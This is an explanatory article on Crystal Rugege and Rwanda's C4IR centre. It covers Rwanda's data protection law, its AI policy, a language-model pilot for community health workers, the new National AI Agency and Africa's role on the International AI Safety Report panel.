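# Crystal Rugege on AI policy in Rwanda and Africa's part in global AI safety

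## Who Crystal Rugege is and what her centre does

Crystal Rugege heads the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda (C4IR Rwanda), a small organisation in Kigali, the Rwandan capital, that designs and tests rules for new technologies. The centre is a partnership between the Rwandan government and the World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation best known for its yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. The Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, popularised the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" to describe the merging of digital, biological and physical technologies, from robotics to cloud computing, but the centre works mostly on artificial intelligence (AI) and data.

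Her centre helped the government with its data protection law and the 2023 National AI Policy, and hosted a continental AI summit in Kigali in April 2025. Rwanda nominated her to the panel that comments on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of general-purpose AI.

### Terms

AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and institutions that guide how people build and use AI. It includes, for example, a ministry's guidelines for buying AI software and a technical standard that a company follows voluntarily.

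Data governance covers the rules on who may collect, share and use data, and on what conditions. For example, before a hospital passes patient records to a software company, it has to know whether the patients must agree, what the company may do with the records and who is responsible for a leak. Because AI systems learn from data, a country that has settled such questions has already settled part of its AI governance, even if the law doesn't mention AI.

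General-purpose AI refers to systems that can do many kinds of task. The main examples today are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then translate, answer questions or write computer code. A program that only looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays is not general-purpose. A regulator can test that program on its one job, but nobody can list in advance everything people will try with a language model.

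AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether from error, misuse or behaviour their makers did not intend. Some researchers use the term mainly for work on the severe dangers of the most capable systems. At Rugege's centre its everyday meaning seems closer to quality control, judging by C4IR Rwanda's *Lead, Data Governance & AI Safety*, a job advertisement for one of its programmes. The job is to assess and audit every AI system the programme uses, from design to retirement, and to set standards for documenting models and explaining their results. It also includes checking that datasets are representative, controlling access to them and keeping the programme within Rwanda's data protection law. Only one listed duty concerns global trends in AI safety, and its purpose is to recommend changes to local practice.

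### From IBM to Kigali

Rugege described her career in *Advancing tech, innovation, and AI governance in Africa* (2024), a Brookings Institution podcast interview with Landry Signé, a senior fellow at the Washington research organisation. She started more than twenty years ago as a software engineer at IBM in Silicon Valley, straight out of university. Her first degree was a bachelor's in computer science from Grambling State University in Louisiana, according to I&M Bank, where she sits on the Rwandan board. According to Africa Tech Summit's *Crystal Rugege*, she spent seven years at IBM's Silicon Valley Lab writing business intelligence software, which banks and retailers use to analyse their own records.

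She told Signé that she found Silicon Valley exciting but wanted to do something with more impact, though she did not yet know what. So she went back to university and earned a master's degree in information systems and management at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where she worked on how technology overlaps with policy, business and society. A few days before the interview, a former boss came across a paper she wrote there in 2008 and sent it to her. According to the author note at the end, she intended to spend her career using technology for sustainable development in Africa.

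Carnegie Mellon hired Rugege in 2009 to set up a campus in Rwanda. The project grew out of Connect Africa, a 2007 conference in Kigali whose hosts included the Rwandan government, the African Union and the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms. The conference endorsed five centres of excellence across the continent to train people in information and communication technology. Rwanda's national plan, Vision 2020, already aimed for a knowledge-based economy, and the government took the lead by inviting Carnegie Mellon to build one of the centres jointly. An exchange programme would have been cheaper and more usual, but Rugege thinks the choice of a full campus was strategic. The university already had experience abroad, with a presence in countries including Qatar, Australia and Portugal.

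She moved to Kigali in 2011, and the first class of about 22 students started in August 2012. By her figures, Carnegie Mellon University Africa had nearly 600 alumni from about 30 African countries in October 2024. An endowment made possible by the Mastercard Foundation was meant to let it enrol up to 200 students a year for degrees in information technology, electrical and computer engineering, and AI. According to Africa Tech Summit, she led the university's business operations and strategy, and it raised more than $12 million under her leadership. Some graduates now help lead Rwanda's ICT sector, so in her present job she deals with a number of former students of the campus she opened.

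In 2020 she left to set up C4IR Rwanda. She told Signé that her first job had prepared her for this by teaching her to be an "intrapreneur", a person who builds something new inside an existing organisation. Carnegie Mellon had given her a one-page memorandum of understanding between the government and the university, and expected her to refine the vision and carry it out. The agreement behind the centre was similarly loose, she said, partly on purpose, because the Forum wants each centre to find a way of working that suits its country and follows national priorities. In both jobs she had to build an institution from nothing while keeping something of the character of its parent bodies and staying true to Rwanda's culture and national agenda.

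This is Rugege's own interpretation of her career, but it fits what is known of the centre. The founding documents left much open, and the programme has changed markedly since.

Rugege still runs the centre, and the World Economic Forum's *Crystal Rugege* lists managing director as her current post. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials to the new National AI Agency on 27 October 2026, and she was not among them. She has also been an independent non-executive director of I&M Bank Rwanda since November 2017. The bank's list of directors includes one who joined in August 2025, but its note on Rugege still describes her as working for Carnegie Mellon. The Africa Soft Power Project's *Crystal Rugege* adds a board seat at Allan & Gill Gray Philanthropy. It also lists her on three advisory bodies: one for Andela, a company that connects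 software developers with employers, one for a United Nations Development Programme initiative on Africa and the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and the Africa Europe Foundation's digital strategy group.

### How the centre is set up

Rwanda and the Forum signed the agreement in January 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *C4IR Rwanda*. Etike (2022), in *Rwanda joins the WEF C4IR Network as the first African country*, places the signing at the annual meeting in Davos. That August the Rwandan Cabinet appointed an advisory board. The *Cabinet Communiqué of 26.08.2020* (Office of the Prime Minister of Rwanda, 2020) lists Paula Ingabire, the minister of ICT and innovation, as the board's chair. It calls the centre the "Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy and Innovation", with "Rwanda C4IR" in brackets, so AI was evidently its main business from the beginning.

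Kagame presided over the centre's formal launch on 31 March 2022. By then the centre had been working for well over a year. Its first large piece of work was advising on Rwanda's data protection law, which had passed before the launch.

The Ministry of ICT and Innovation hosts the centre, which belongs to a network that the World Economic Forum started in 2017 so that countries could cooperate on the responsible adoption of new technology. The Forum's *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (2022) put the number of centres at 15 on four continents. Rugege counted 19 in October 2024, and hers was still the only one in Africa. Rwanda is meant to both contribute to the network and draw on it. The Forum undertook to share policies and frameworks from Kigali with the other centres, and a Rwandan health project had by then adopted the Forum's Chatbots RESET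 framework.

The Forum describes the centre's job as helping others to design, test and refine "governance protocols and policy frameworks". The centre advises ministers, who may ask it to review a draft law, as one did soon after it opened. It also brings together the businesses, officials and other groups whom a rule would affect, finds out where they disagree and gives the ministry a summary of their views. Finally, it runs pilots, which are small trials of a technology or a set of rules in real conditions, before the government decides whether to extend it. *Rwanda launches Center Fourth Industrial Revolution*, published on the day of the launch in The New Times, Kigali's English-language daily, included a description of the centre as a "do-tank" rather than a think-tank.

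The centre cannot make law. Parliament passes Rwanda's laws and the Cabinet approves national policies, so the centre's recommendations have effect only if Parliament, the Cabinet or a ministry takes them up. Even on policy documents, the centre has a supporting role. For example, MINICT's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy for the Republic of Rwanda* (2023) lists the ministry and the utilities regulator as developers and the centre as one of three supporters, alongside a German development programme and a non-profit, The Future Society.

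Ingabire made much the same distinction in June 2026, when the Cabinet approved the National AI Agency. In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved national AI agency*, she described the centre as a platform for policy innovation, coordinating interested parties and experiments in regulation. She said the agency would not replace the centre but would put AI to use on a national scale.

The centre has no formal powers, so its influence depends on access, and it has a lot of it. It is closely tied to the ministry that asks for its advice, and the Cabinet put that ministry's minister at the head of its advisory board. Its suggestions probably reach decision-makers faster than those of an outside research institute would. But this closeness makes the centre less independent, and it is hard to imagine it publicly opposing its host ministry on a bill. It is also hard for outsiders to tell how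 much of a policy came from Rugege's staff, because usually only the ministry's name is on it.

The Forum lists a core team of six, including Rugege, a head of AI and a strategy lead. That list leaves out the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a later and more operational programme. PC Tech Magazine's *Rwanda, Gates Foundation Sign MoU to Establish an AI Scaling Hub* reported that the ministry and the Gates Foundation agreed during the Kigali summit to create the hub, with the centre as its host, to find promising AI applications and spread them across the country. The data governance and safety post in the centre's advertisement belongs to the hub. Whoever holds it audits the AI systems and reports to the hub's director, whose task is to scale them up. This arrangement is common in young organisations and may work well, but it gives the auditor less protection than reporting separately to Rugege or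 the advisory board would.

### From rules to applications

The hub is part of a wider change in the centre's work. Rugege told Signé that the centre's first strategy ran for three years from 2020 and dealt with what she called an "enabling governance environment". The staff asked which laws, policies and frameworks Rwanda would need to use AI and other data-intensive technologies for its national priorities. They deliberately started with rules, on the theory that companies and ministries would innovate more readily and more responsibly once they knew what the rules were.

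A five-year strategy followed in 2024. Its first priority is an AI innovation lab, where the centre builds and pilots applications that serve the public interest. Health and agriculture come first because the social and economic gains there could be large. Rugege also mentioned conferences and business events, one of Rwanda's fastest-growing industries. The lab needs data, and other ministries hold much of what would be useful. As part of the centre's continuing work on data governance, it and the ICT ministry were negotiating partnerships with those ministries to agree on terms for sharing data and to assemble datasets good enough for a pilot.

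The second priority is what the strategy calls "talent development and knowledge circulation". The government already had programmes to train coders, data scientists and AI engineers, and the centre did not want to duplicate them. Rugege kept meeting Africans abroad who worked on AI at companies such as Google and Microsoft or at leading universities, and who told her they would like to apply their skills to problems in the communities they came from. So the centre planned a platform where such experts could register and then mentor people on the continent or, more important in her view, join them in research projects and businesses. Its first step was an AI fellowship programme, which it launched in Davos in January 2024 with its sister centre in the United Arab Emirates, allAfrica reported.

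The third priority is Africa's voice in global AI governance. Rugege had noticed that few Africans attended international meetings on the subject, although the continent will supply a large share of the world's future workers. She also admitted that Africa has basic problems to fix at home, above all infrastructure. She gave Rwanda as an example of progress, saying that about 97% of its people have access to broadband but far fewer make full use of it.

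Domestic rule-making was the whole point of the centre's first strategy, which covered three years, but it is not a separate priority in the second. Two of the second strategy's priorities concern building things and training people, and the other is about governance abroad. The domestic work may have been largely done, with the data law in force and the National AI Policy published, or the centre may have moved towards work that donors and ministries were keener to support. Rugege was summarising both strategies in conversation, and the five-year plan may well give domestic rules more room than her summary did. She did say explicitly that the third priority first led to the decision to host the Kigali summit.

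## How the centre shaped Rwanda's data law, AI policy and health pilots

### The data protection law

Rwanda began drafting a data protection law in mid-2019, the year it ratified the African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data. C4IR Rwanda opened about a year later, and reviewing the draft was one of the first tasks the minister of ICT gave it. Rugege told the Brookings Institution that her staff noticed "a gap in perspectives" on how the law would affect different groups. So they consulted banks, telecoms companies, small businesses and cloud providers, many of which have their headquarters abroad, and summarised their views for the ministry.

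The obvious model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data law. Rugege did not want Rwanda simply to copy it, because the country's economy and society work so differently from Europe's. She said that small firms might struggle to comply, and that it was unclear how people without digital skills could give meaningful consent to the use of their data.

The Rwanda Information Society Authority, a government agency, started the consultation in January 2020 and the centre supported it, according to the Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *Rwanda Passes New Law Protecting Personal Data*. The centre had not yet opened when the consultation started, so Rugege's staff must have joined work already under way. The Chamber of Deputies adopted the law on 12 August 2021, and the government published it in the Official Gazette on 15 October as *Law relating to the protection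 of personal data and privacy* (2021). Organisations then had two years to comply.

The law makes little allowance for small firms, and none of its 70 article titles mentions them. A five-person grocery delivery company that keeps its customers' phone numbers in a spreadsheet is a "data controller", because it decides why and how to use the numbers. Under Article 29, in the English text of Arxia's *Rwanda's law on the protection of personal data and privacy*, anyone who intends to be a controller must register with the supervisory authority. Article 40 in the same edition requires a controller that is a "public or private corporate body" to appoint a data protection officer, with an exception only for courts.

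On both points the Rwandan law is stricter than the European one. The GDPR has no general duty to register, and it requires a data protection officer only for public bodies and organisations whose main business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data. The company in Kigali must do both, though a grocery company in Lyon would probably have to do neither. Arxia lists failure to do either as an offence under Article 53. The accounting network PKF (2023) gives the fine as 2 to 5 million Rwandan francs, roughly $1,400 to $3,500, or 1% of global turnover. The minimum of 2 million francs is the same for firms of any size. The main relief for small firms was therefore the two-year delay, although further regulations under Article 66 could lighten their duties.

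Lawmakers did more about consent. The New Times reported that companies of any size must be able to prove they obtained it, and that people must be told their rights in a language they understand. The language requirement helps a farmer who speaks only Kinyarwanda, the national language, and would otherwise have to sign an English form. It does less for someone who understands every word but doesn't know what an app might do with a phone number. The law also includes a right to representation, which PwC's *Celebrating International Data Privacy Day* says has no counterpart in the GDPR. But PwC describes it as a right for minors and people with medical impairments, so a healthy adult who has never used a smartphone does not seem to qualify.

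The law had mixed results for cloud providers, the group most likely to be abroad. When it passed, Rugege praised data governance that could "enable cross-border data flows". However, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Law No. 058/2021 relating to the protection of personal data*, organisations must store personal data in Rwanda unless the authority gives them a certificate to store it elsewhere. A start-up can still keep personal data on servers rented from an American company, but it needs this certificate if the servers are outside Rwanda.

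The ministry thanks the centre for supporting the process but does not link it to any clause, so it is hard to say how far the consultation changed the wording. The duties on small firms suggest that other aims, such as matching international standards, outweighed those firms' concerns. Those duties matter more now than they did at first. allAfrica's opinion article *Why 2026 Is the Year of Accountability for Data Controllers and Processors* (January 2026) described a move from raising awareness to enforcement, and warned companies that a registration certificate was only the beginning.

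### The National AI Policy

The government took a softer approach to AI. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *The National AI Policy*, published in 2023, is a plan for adopting AI and not a law. The ministry ran eight workshops and eight surveys with more than 120 participants, and arrived at 14 recommendations in six priority areas:

- skills and AI literacy
- infrastructure and computing capacity
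- data strategy
- AI in the public sector
- AI in the private sector
- practical ethical guidelines

The ministry calls the first three "enablers", the next two "accelerators" and only the last a "safeguard". The utilities regulator wrote the guidelines, which deal with risks at each stage of an AI system's life but do not legally bind companies. The plan was to revise them every year at a public forum and to have ethics officers in government institutions promote them.

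Rugege said the centre's main job was to work out what AI could do for Rwanda's economy and which sectors would gain most. The centre worked with the consulting firm McKinsey to develop more than 30 use cases in nine sectors. A use case is a specific job for AI, such as recognising a crop disease from a photograph. She wanted the list to make the policy "less theoretical", so that ministries would know what to try and investors would know what to fund. The policy singles out five sectors for closer study: healthcare, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transport, and agriculture. It also includes a commitment to identify promising use cases, so the centre's list may have been at least as useful for carrying out the policy as for writing it.

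### Whether binding AI rules are premature

Rugege defended the lack of binding rules in October 2024. She said few people and organisations in Rwanda used AI, so "strong governance instruments are not really appropriate". She also said the country did not yet know enough about how AI would affect it. The government wanted a policy that encouraged innovation but had guardrails to keep AI safe and inclusive.

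Her experience with the data law makes this more persuasive. A country that regulates before it has its own evidence will probably borrow another country's rules, and small firms then have to comply even with the parts that do not fit. Rwanda also already had binding rules that affect AI. Article 21 of the data law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based on automated processing. Arxia lists the exceptions as explicit consent, contracts and decisions that another law authorises. A bank that lets software reject loan applications therefore already has legal duties, whether or not anyone calls the software AI.

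But a faulty program used by one hospital system or ministry can harm many people even while national adoption is close to zero. And if nobody has a duty to report failures, the evidence Rugege was waiting for may never arrive. Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, gives an example in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to AI Governance* (2026). Dealers in Rwanda already sell imported cars with self-driving hardware, although the authorities have not certified the self-driving features. If a driver switched them on and hit someone, it would be unclear under Rwandan law who was liable.

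Mugisha nevertheless defends the government's original choice. He thinks it made sense to train people before legislating, because a regulator who cannot read a risk assessment cannot enforce a rule that depends on one. This "skills first" argument differs from Rugege's. She thought Rwanda knew too little about the effects of AI, while he is concerned with whether its officials understand the technology. Her argument therefore weakens as adoption grows, while his weakens as training succeeds.

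He thinks that time has come. He wants an AI Act that turns the policy's five ethical principles into legal standards for high-risk systems and for machines such as robots. Both the companies that build such systems and those that use them would have to keep assessing the risks, along the lines of Article 9 of the EU's AI Act. (In the EU, that article binds providers, and the organisations that use their systems have separate and lighter duties.)

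The skills-first account has two problems. One is the claim that about 70% of the policy concerns skills, which originated with Paula Ingabire, the minister of ICT, and is repeated by Mugisha. Skills make up one of the six priority areas and four of the 14 recommendations. The implementation plan has 21 activities for skills but at least 18 for infrastructure alone, so 70% cannot be a share of activities either. The figure may refer to money.

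The other problem is that the skilled people may not stay. In allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026), Carl Mabuka, who helps run a software company in Kigali, recalled looking for someone to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda. He could think of two people, and both were busy for the year. He wrote that a good engineer can earn in a month from a company in Berlin what a local contract pays in a quarter. Mabuka admits that his company would gain from a larger pool of engineers, but Hanyurwimfura (2026), a professor at the University of Rwanda, also found too few AI specialists in the country in *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence*. Hanyurwimfura adds that Rwanda lacks clear enforcement mechanisms and institutions able to monitor compliance.

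Rugege's argument therefore works well against a broad AI law in 2023, but less well against a few narrow duties, such as reporting serious failures or settling who pays for an injury, because these would be a small burden where few people use AI. She also didn't say what level of adoption would justify stronger rules, so a government can keep calling them premature indefinitely.

### A language model for community health workers

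The centre's best-documented pilot is in healthcare. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who have limited medical training and are often the first people a patient sees. They treat common conditions such as malaria and refer other patients to a health centre. They currently follow a fixed series of questions, on paper or in a smartphone app. Patients whose symptoms do not fit the questions may go to a health centre too late or go unnecessarily.

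In about 2023, the centre and Digital Umuganda, a Kigali language technology company, began building a system to give these workers advice from a large language model. The Gates Foundation funded the work. A phone records the health worker's conversation with the patient, and speech recognition software turns it into text. Because most of the workers use Kinyarwanda, translation software then puts the text into English. The language model recommends whether to refer the patient, lists possible diagnoses and suggests a treatment plan. In ordinary use, the health worker would see this advice and make the decision.

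Errors add up along such a chain. If transcription, translation and the model's advice were each right 95% of the time (an invented figure), and a mistake in one step did not affect the chance of a mistake in another, all three would be right in about 86% of consultations (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). About one patient in seven would get a faulty result. Improving a single step to 99% would raise the overall rate to about 89%.

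In practice, some errors matter more than others. A wrong word in a greeting doesn't affect the advice, and a language model can often recover a garbled word. But if the software drops the "not" from "not bleeding", the advice will be wrong even if every later step works perfectly.

Translation was a weak point in practice. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) first used Digital Umuganda's software to translate 2,784 questions from health workers. Professional linguists left only 586 (21%) of the translations unchanged. The team then switched to GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, and the linguists left 2,711 of the remaining 2,825 (96%) unchanged. Many of the corrections may have been minor, but the difference is large.

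That study mainly aimed to compare language models with Rwandan clinicians. The researchers asked 101 health workers in four districts to record questions about typical patients. Nurses discarded 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings, and most of the rest were usable questions with enough detail to answer. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then answered 5,422 of them, and so did five models. Six experienced doctors scored the answers to a random sample of questions on 11 criteria, including medical accuracy, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. After the team removed questions on which the doctors could not agree, 506 remained.

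| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Best models, average score out of 5 | Gemini-2: 4.49; GPT-4o: 4.48 |
| Gemini-2's average lead over general practitioners | 0.83 points |
| Average loss when models worked in Kinyarwanda | 0.15 points |
| Cost of an answer from a general practitioner | $5.43 |
| Cost of an answer from a model | $0.0035 in English, $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda |

All five models beat the clinicians in English. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron-70B produced nothing usable, but the other four still beat the clinicians. These models are old, and current ones would probably score higher.

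The result is impressive, but it covers only the last step of the chain, because linguists had checked every transcript and translation before the models received them. Each test was a single question and answer, without the follow-up questions a doctor would ask on the phone. The judges seem to have liked the models' long, well-organised answers. The clinicians, whom the researchers paid per answer, wrote briefly and lost many points for leaving things out. Good marks for written answers also don't show that patients would be healthier.

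Rutunda and colleagues calculated that if every health worker asked one question per working day, having people review the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the rate they paid their own evaluators. A later paper, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, uses the same questions to study whether language models could review the answers instead.

The centre's role in this work is mostly organisational. One of its staff co-wrote the comparison, and researchers have to apply through the centre for the full dataset. The Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which carries out the health ministry's programmes, holds the data and shares it only if Rwandans get fair value in return. Rugege and 13 others co-wrote a short article about this kind of research, *Trials for LLM-supported clinical decisions in African primary healthcare* (Mateen, Menon and colleagues, 2025).

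To test the whole chain, the partners set up a silent field trial, in which the system runs on real consultations but nobody uses its output to treat a patient. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, planned to record 800 consultations by 100 health workers in two north-western districts, Nyabihu and Musanze. Half the recordings would come from workers who use the app and half from those who use paper. Panels of three doctors decide whether each patient needed a referral, and the researchers compare the panel's decision with the health worker's and the model's. They expected the health workers to be right about 73% of the time and hoped the model would do 15 to 20 percentage points better. The centre hosts the server that stores the recordings.

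The trial's design protects patients and includes a check on speech recognition. Kinyarwanda speakers review a random fifth of the recordings, and an error rate of 15% or more triggers a review of the trial. But in the main comparison, the doctors reach their verdict from the transcript alone. If the software has left out a symptom, they won't know about it, and they may give the model full marks for advice that was wrong for the patient and mark down the health worker, who heard the patient, for being right. A second comparison uses what happened to patients over the following days, which should catch some of these cases. The trial also leaves out emergencies, where a missed referral would do the most harm.

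PATH, the global health non-profit that leads the trial, promised results for September 2025 in *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025). It also hoped to move on to a trial with real treatment decisions by the end of that year. Menon and colleagues later gave December 2025 as the date for results. A year after that, no results appear to have been published, so nobody outside the project can say how well the full chain works.

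Studies elsewhere give reasons for caution. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that randomly gave some clinical officers help from a language model and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The model did no detectable harm, but any benefit was probably modest. Rwanda's community health workers might gain more from advice because they have less training than clinical officers.

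Both Rwandan studies depend heavily on doctors who read about patients but never meet them. In a Nigerian study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred care plans that health workers had revised with a model's help. Doctors who had examined the same patients in person, however, saw little or no improvement.

Health workers also cannot be relied on to catch bad advice. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026) describes a tool whose recommendations were actively harmful in 7.8% of encounters (115), and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. The tool also removed risks from the clinicians' original notes in 118 encounters.

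A language model also has to work better than simpler tools. CHW Central (2026) reported that referrals in Rwanda fell by about 24% after health workers began using a smartphone tool that guided them through symptom checks and treatment decisions. This drop is good only if patients who need referrals still get them, but such a tool needs no translation and is much easier to check than a language model.

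### The National AI Agency

The Cabinet approved a National AI Agency on 8 June 2026. Ingabire told The New Times that the AI policy, the data law and years of investment had made Rwanda one of Africa's leaders in AI readiness, "but readiness is not the same as delivery". Several institutions worked on AI, but none was responsible for deploying it nationwide. She named five obstacles: slow implementation and shortages of usable data, computing power, talent and investment.

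This was partly an admission that the 2023 plan had fallen short. The policy called for a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry, which was to open in the first year and coordinate the work of other institutions. The minister's statement three years later that nobody had a single mandate suggests that the office had not done this effectively.

The work of the centre and the agency overlaps, though their formal roles are distinct. The centre is meant to keep its policy experiments, while the agency builds infrastructure, develops talent and spreads working applications. But the agency's remit also includes AI ethics and safety, and the centre has moved from writing rules to building applications. Mugisha also points out that the agency seems designed more to promote AI than to enforce rules on it. Because the agency has to show quick results, it may not be the best judge of whether a health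 tool is ready.

In June, Mabuka complained that the agency had "no budget, no timeline, no staffing". The staffing began on 27 October, when President Kagame appointed three executives, according to allAfrica's *National AI Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026). Olivier Twagirayezu became chief operations officer. He had directed the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub at Rugege's centre since 2025, so the agency has taken one of the centre's most experienced managers in the work the agency is meant to do. Jessica Ingabire, a former analyst in the president's office with a master's degree in technology and policy from MIT, became chief delivery officer. Robert Kayinamura became chief strategy and partnerships officer. None of the three posts is specifically for ethics or safety.

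## What her seat on the International AI Safety Report panel allows

Rugege advises Rwanda's government, which can turn her advice into rules. Her formal role in global AI safety is smaller. She comments on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which other people write and which contains no policy recommendations.

The Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can manage them. It originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 30 countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

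### The rules for panel members

Under the procedure in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), each country that attended the summit nominates one person to the Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio chooses the writers and a separate group of senior advisers. The panel should meet at least twice while the writers work on a report, and its members comment on drafts. A secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits.

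If members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if they cannot find one, Bengio decides. He also has the final say on the Report's scope and wording. Members then receive a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Suppose a draft stated that language models work well in African languages, but the only evidence came from tests in Swahili. Rugege could point this out in her comments, argue for a change at a meeting and finally ask for a footnote, but she could not make Bengio change the sentence.

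A panel member can probably achieve more before the report is drafted. In his foreword to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024), Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and later commenting on the full text. Comments on a draft can correct what it says about a topic, but they come late for adding a topic that the plan left out.

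### Whether the rules still applied in 2026

The British government wrote most of these rules for the first report only. The general principles, such as objectivity and neutrality on policy, apply to any edition. But a clause limits the parts on the Chair's powers, the panel and dissent to the two versions of the first report. The government also called for the whole document to be reviewed and updated before later reports.

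The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) confirms that the first full edition followed the rules. No revised rules seem to have been published for the second. In July 2025, while the second edition was under way, a new list of members appeared on the web page that hosts the rules, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The page still included the 2024 rules and a statement that the Report can note dissenting views. Members could therefore probably still dissent, although the clause granting that right had formally expired.

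According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers and the Chair consider the feedback and use it "where appropriate". The second edition therefore kept government nomination, comments on drafts and Bengio's leadership. Its short account of the process does not mention a minimum number of meetings or a right to a footnote.

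It also states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy. The same wording appeared in Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a short update from October 2025, but not beside the panel's names in the January 2025 edition. The wording protects governments from seeming to have approved the findings, but it may also discourage some kinds of comment. If Rugege pointed out that a figure on AI use in Africa was out of date, that would clearly be technical feedback, but if she said the Report should cover electronic waste, the writers could reply that this was a matter of priorities.

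### What Rugege did

Rugege has been Rwanda's nominee since at least the interim version and is a listed author of both full editions. The Social Science Research Council (2025) names her in its catalogue entry for the first, and Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists her among Bengio's 91 co-authors. This authorship is looser than usual because, according to its disclaimer, the Report does not necessarily represent the views of anyone in the writing or advisory groups, so nobody can quote a passage as Rugege's opinion.

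Her printed affiliation has changed, but she has kept the same job. The interim version puts her at the "National Center for AI and Innovation Policy", which is close to the name the Rwandan Cabinet used in 2020. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists her under the "Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution". The first name sounds like a state agency and the second like a branch of the World Economic Forum's network, and C4IR Rwanda is a bit of both. The contributor list at the front of the 2026 edition gives only the nominating countries and refers readers to a website for the names.

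None of her comments on the drafts appear to be public, and there is no sign of a dissent under her name. Dissent was possible in the interim version, which has a one-page section called "Differing views". Neither full edition lists such a section in its contents, though a footnote could serve the same purpose. She may have agreed with the text, secured changes before she needed a footnote, or had little to say. There is therefore no basis for crediting her with any particular passage or blaming her for an omission.

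Members also have a duty after publication to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a July 2025 notice listing the panel. There seems to be no public record of a Rwandan event or statement that did this. Rugege may have briefed ministers privately, which would fit how her centre usually works.

The Philippines offers an example of a public effort to promote the report. In February 2025, Jocelle Batapa-Sigue (2025), then an undersecretary in the country's ICT department, publicised the first edition as a guide for national AI policy and drew attention to the Filipino panel member, Dominic Ligot. This took little more than a press statement. The British government had already translated the executive summary into French, which many educated Rwandans read, but not into Kinyarwanda.

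Promotion at home matters because African governments pay little attention to AI safety. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, reviewed speeches, press releases and national AI strategies and found that governments across the continent were very interested in AI's opportunities but much less interested in its safety. As a panel member with access to a ministry, Rugege is well placed to change that in Rwanda, and she can try without Bengio's agreement.

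### African input to the 2026 edition

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries among the 29 that nominated members for the 2026 edition. They make up about 10% of the countries, while Africa has more than a quarter of the world's states and nearly a fifth of its people. The same three were on the panel for the first edition, when there were 30 countries. The United States had a nominee then but is not on the 2026 list. Africa's share is low because the panel's membership depends on whom Britain invited to Bletchley Park in 2023, and Rugege's comments cannot change that membership.

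African involvement in the other roles moved in two directions between the editions:

| Role | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| African countries with a nominee | 3 of 30 | 3 of 29 |
| Writers listed at an African institution | None | None |
| Senior advisers with African expertise | Olubayo Adekanmbi, Jane Munga | Jane Munga |
| African organisations among outside reviewers | 2 of 33 | 5 of 48 |

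The first edition's writing group included Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI governance in Africa and was then at the Brookings Institution, but she is not among the second edition's writers. Adekanmbi, who had led Data Science Nigeria, is no longer an adviser. Munga works for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think-tank.

The five reviewers in 2026 were the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Equiano Institute, the Certa Foundation, the technology firm Qhala, and Digital Umuganda. Digital Umuganda is a useful inclusion because it builds the language software for the health worker project at Rugege's centre, and its staff know from experience how badly software can handle Kinyarwanda. The 2026 edition acknowledges that AI systems perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data, but nothing shows who, if anyone, prompted that sentence.

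More African organisations commented on the second edition, but fewer people with African expertise helped to write it or advised its writers. This was probably a loss overall, because reviewers respond to a draft in which the writers have already chosen which studies to cite and how to frame the risks.

### The narrower scope

The biggest change to the Report in 2026 was that Bengio and his writers narrowed it to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also covered issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

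The footnote describes only part of the change. The number of sections on separate risks fell from 13 in the first edition to eight in the second. The second edition also drops the sections on market concentration and on the "global AI R&D divide", the gap between the few countries that develop advanced AI and the rest. Its only new subject is human autonomy, including people's habit of trusting AI output without checking it.

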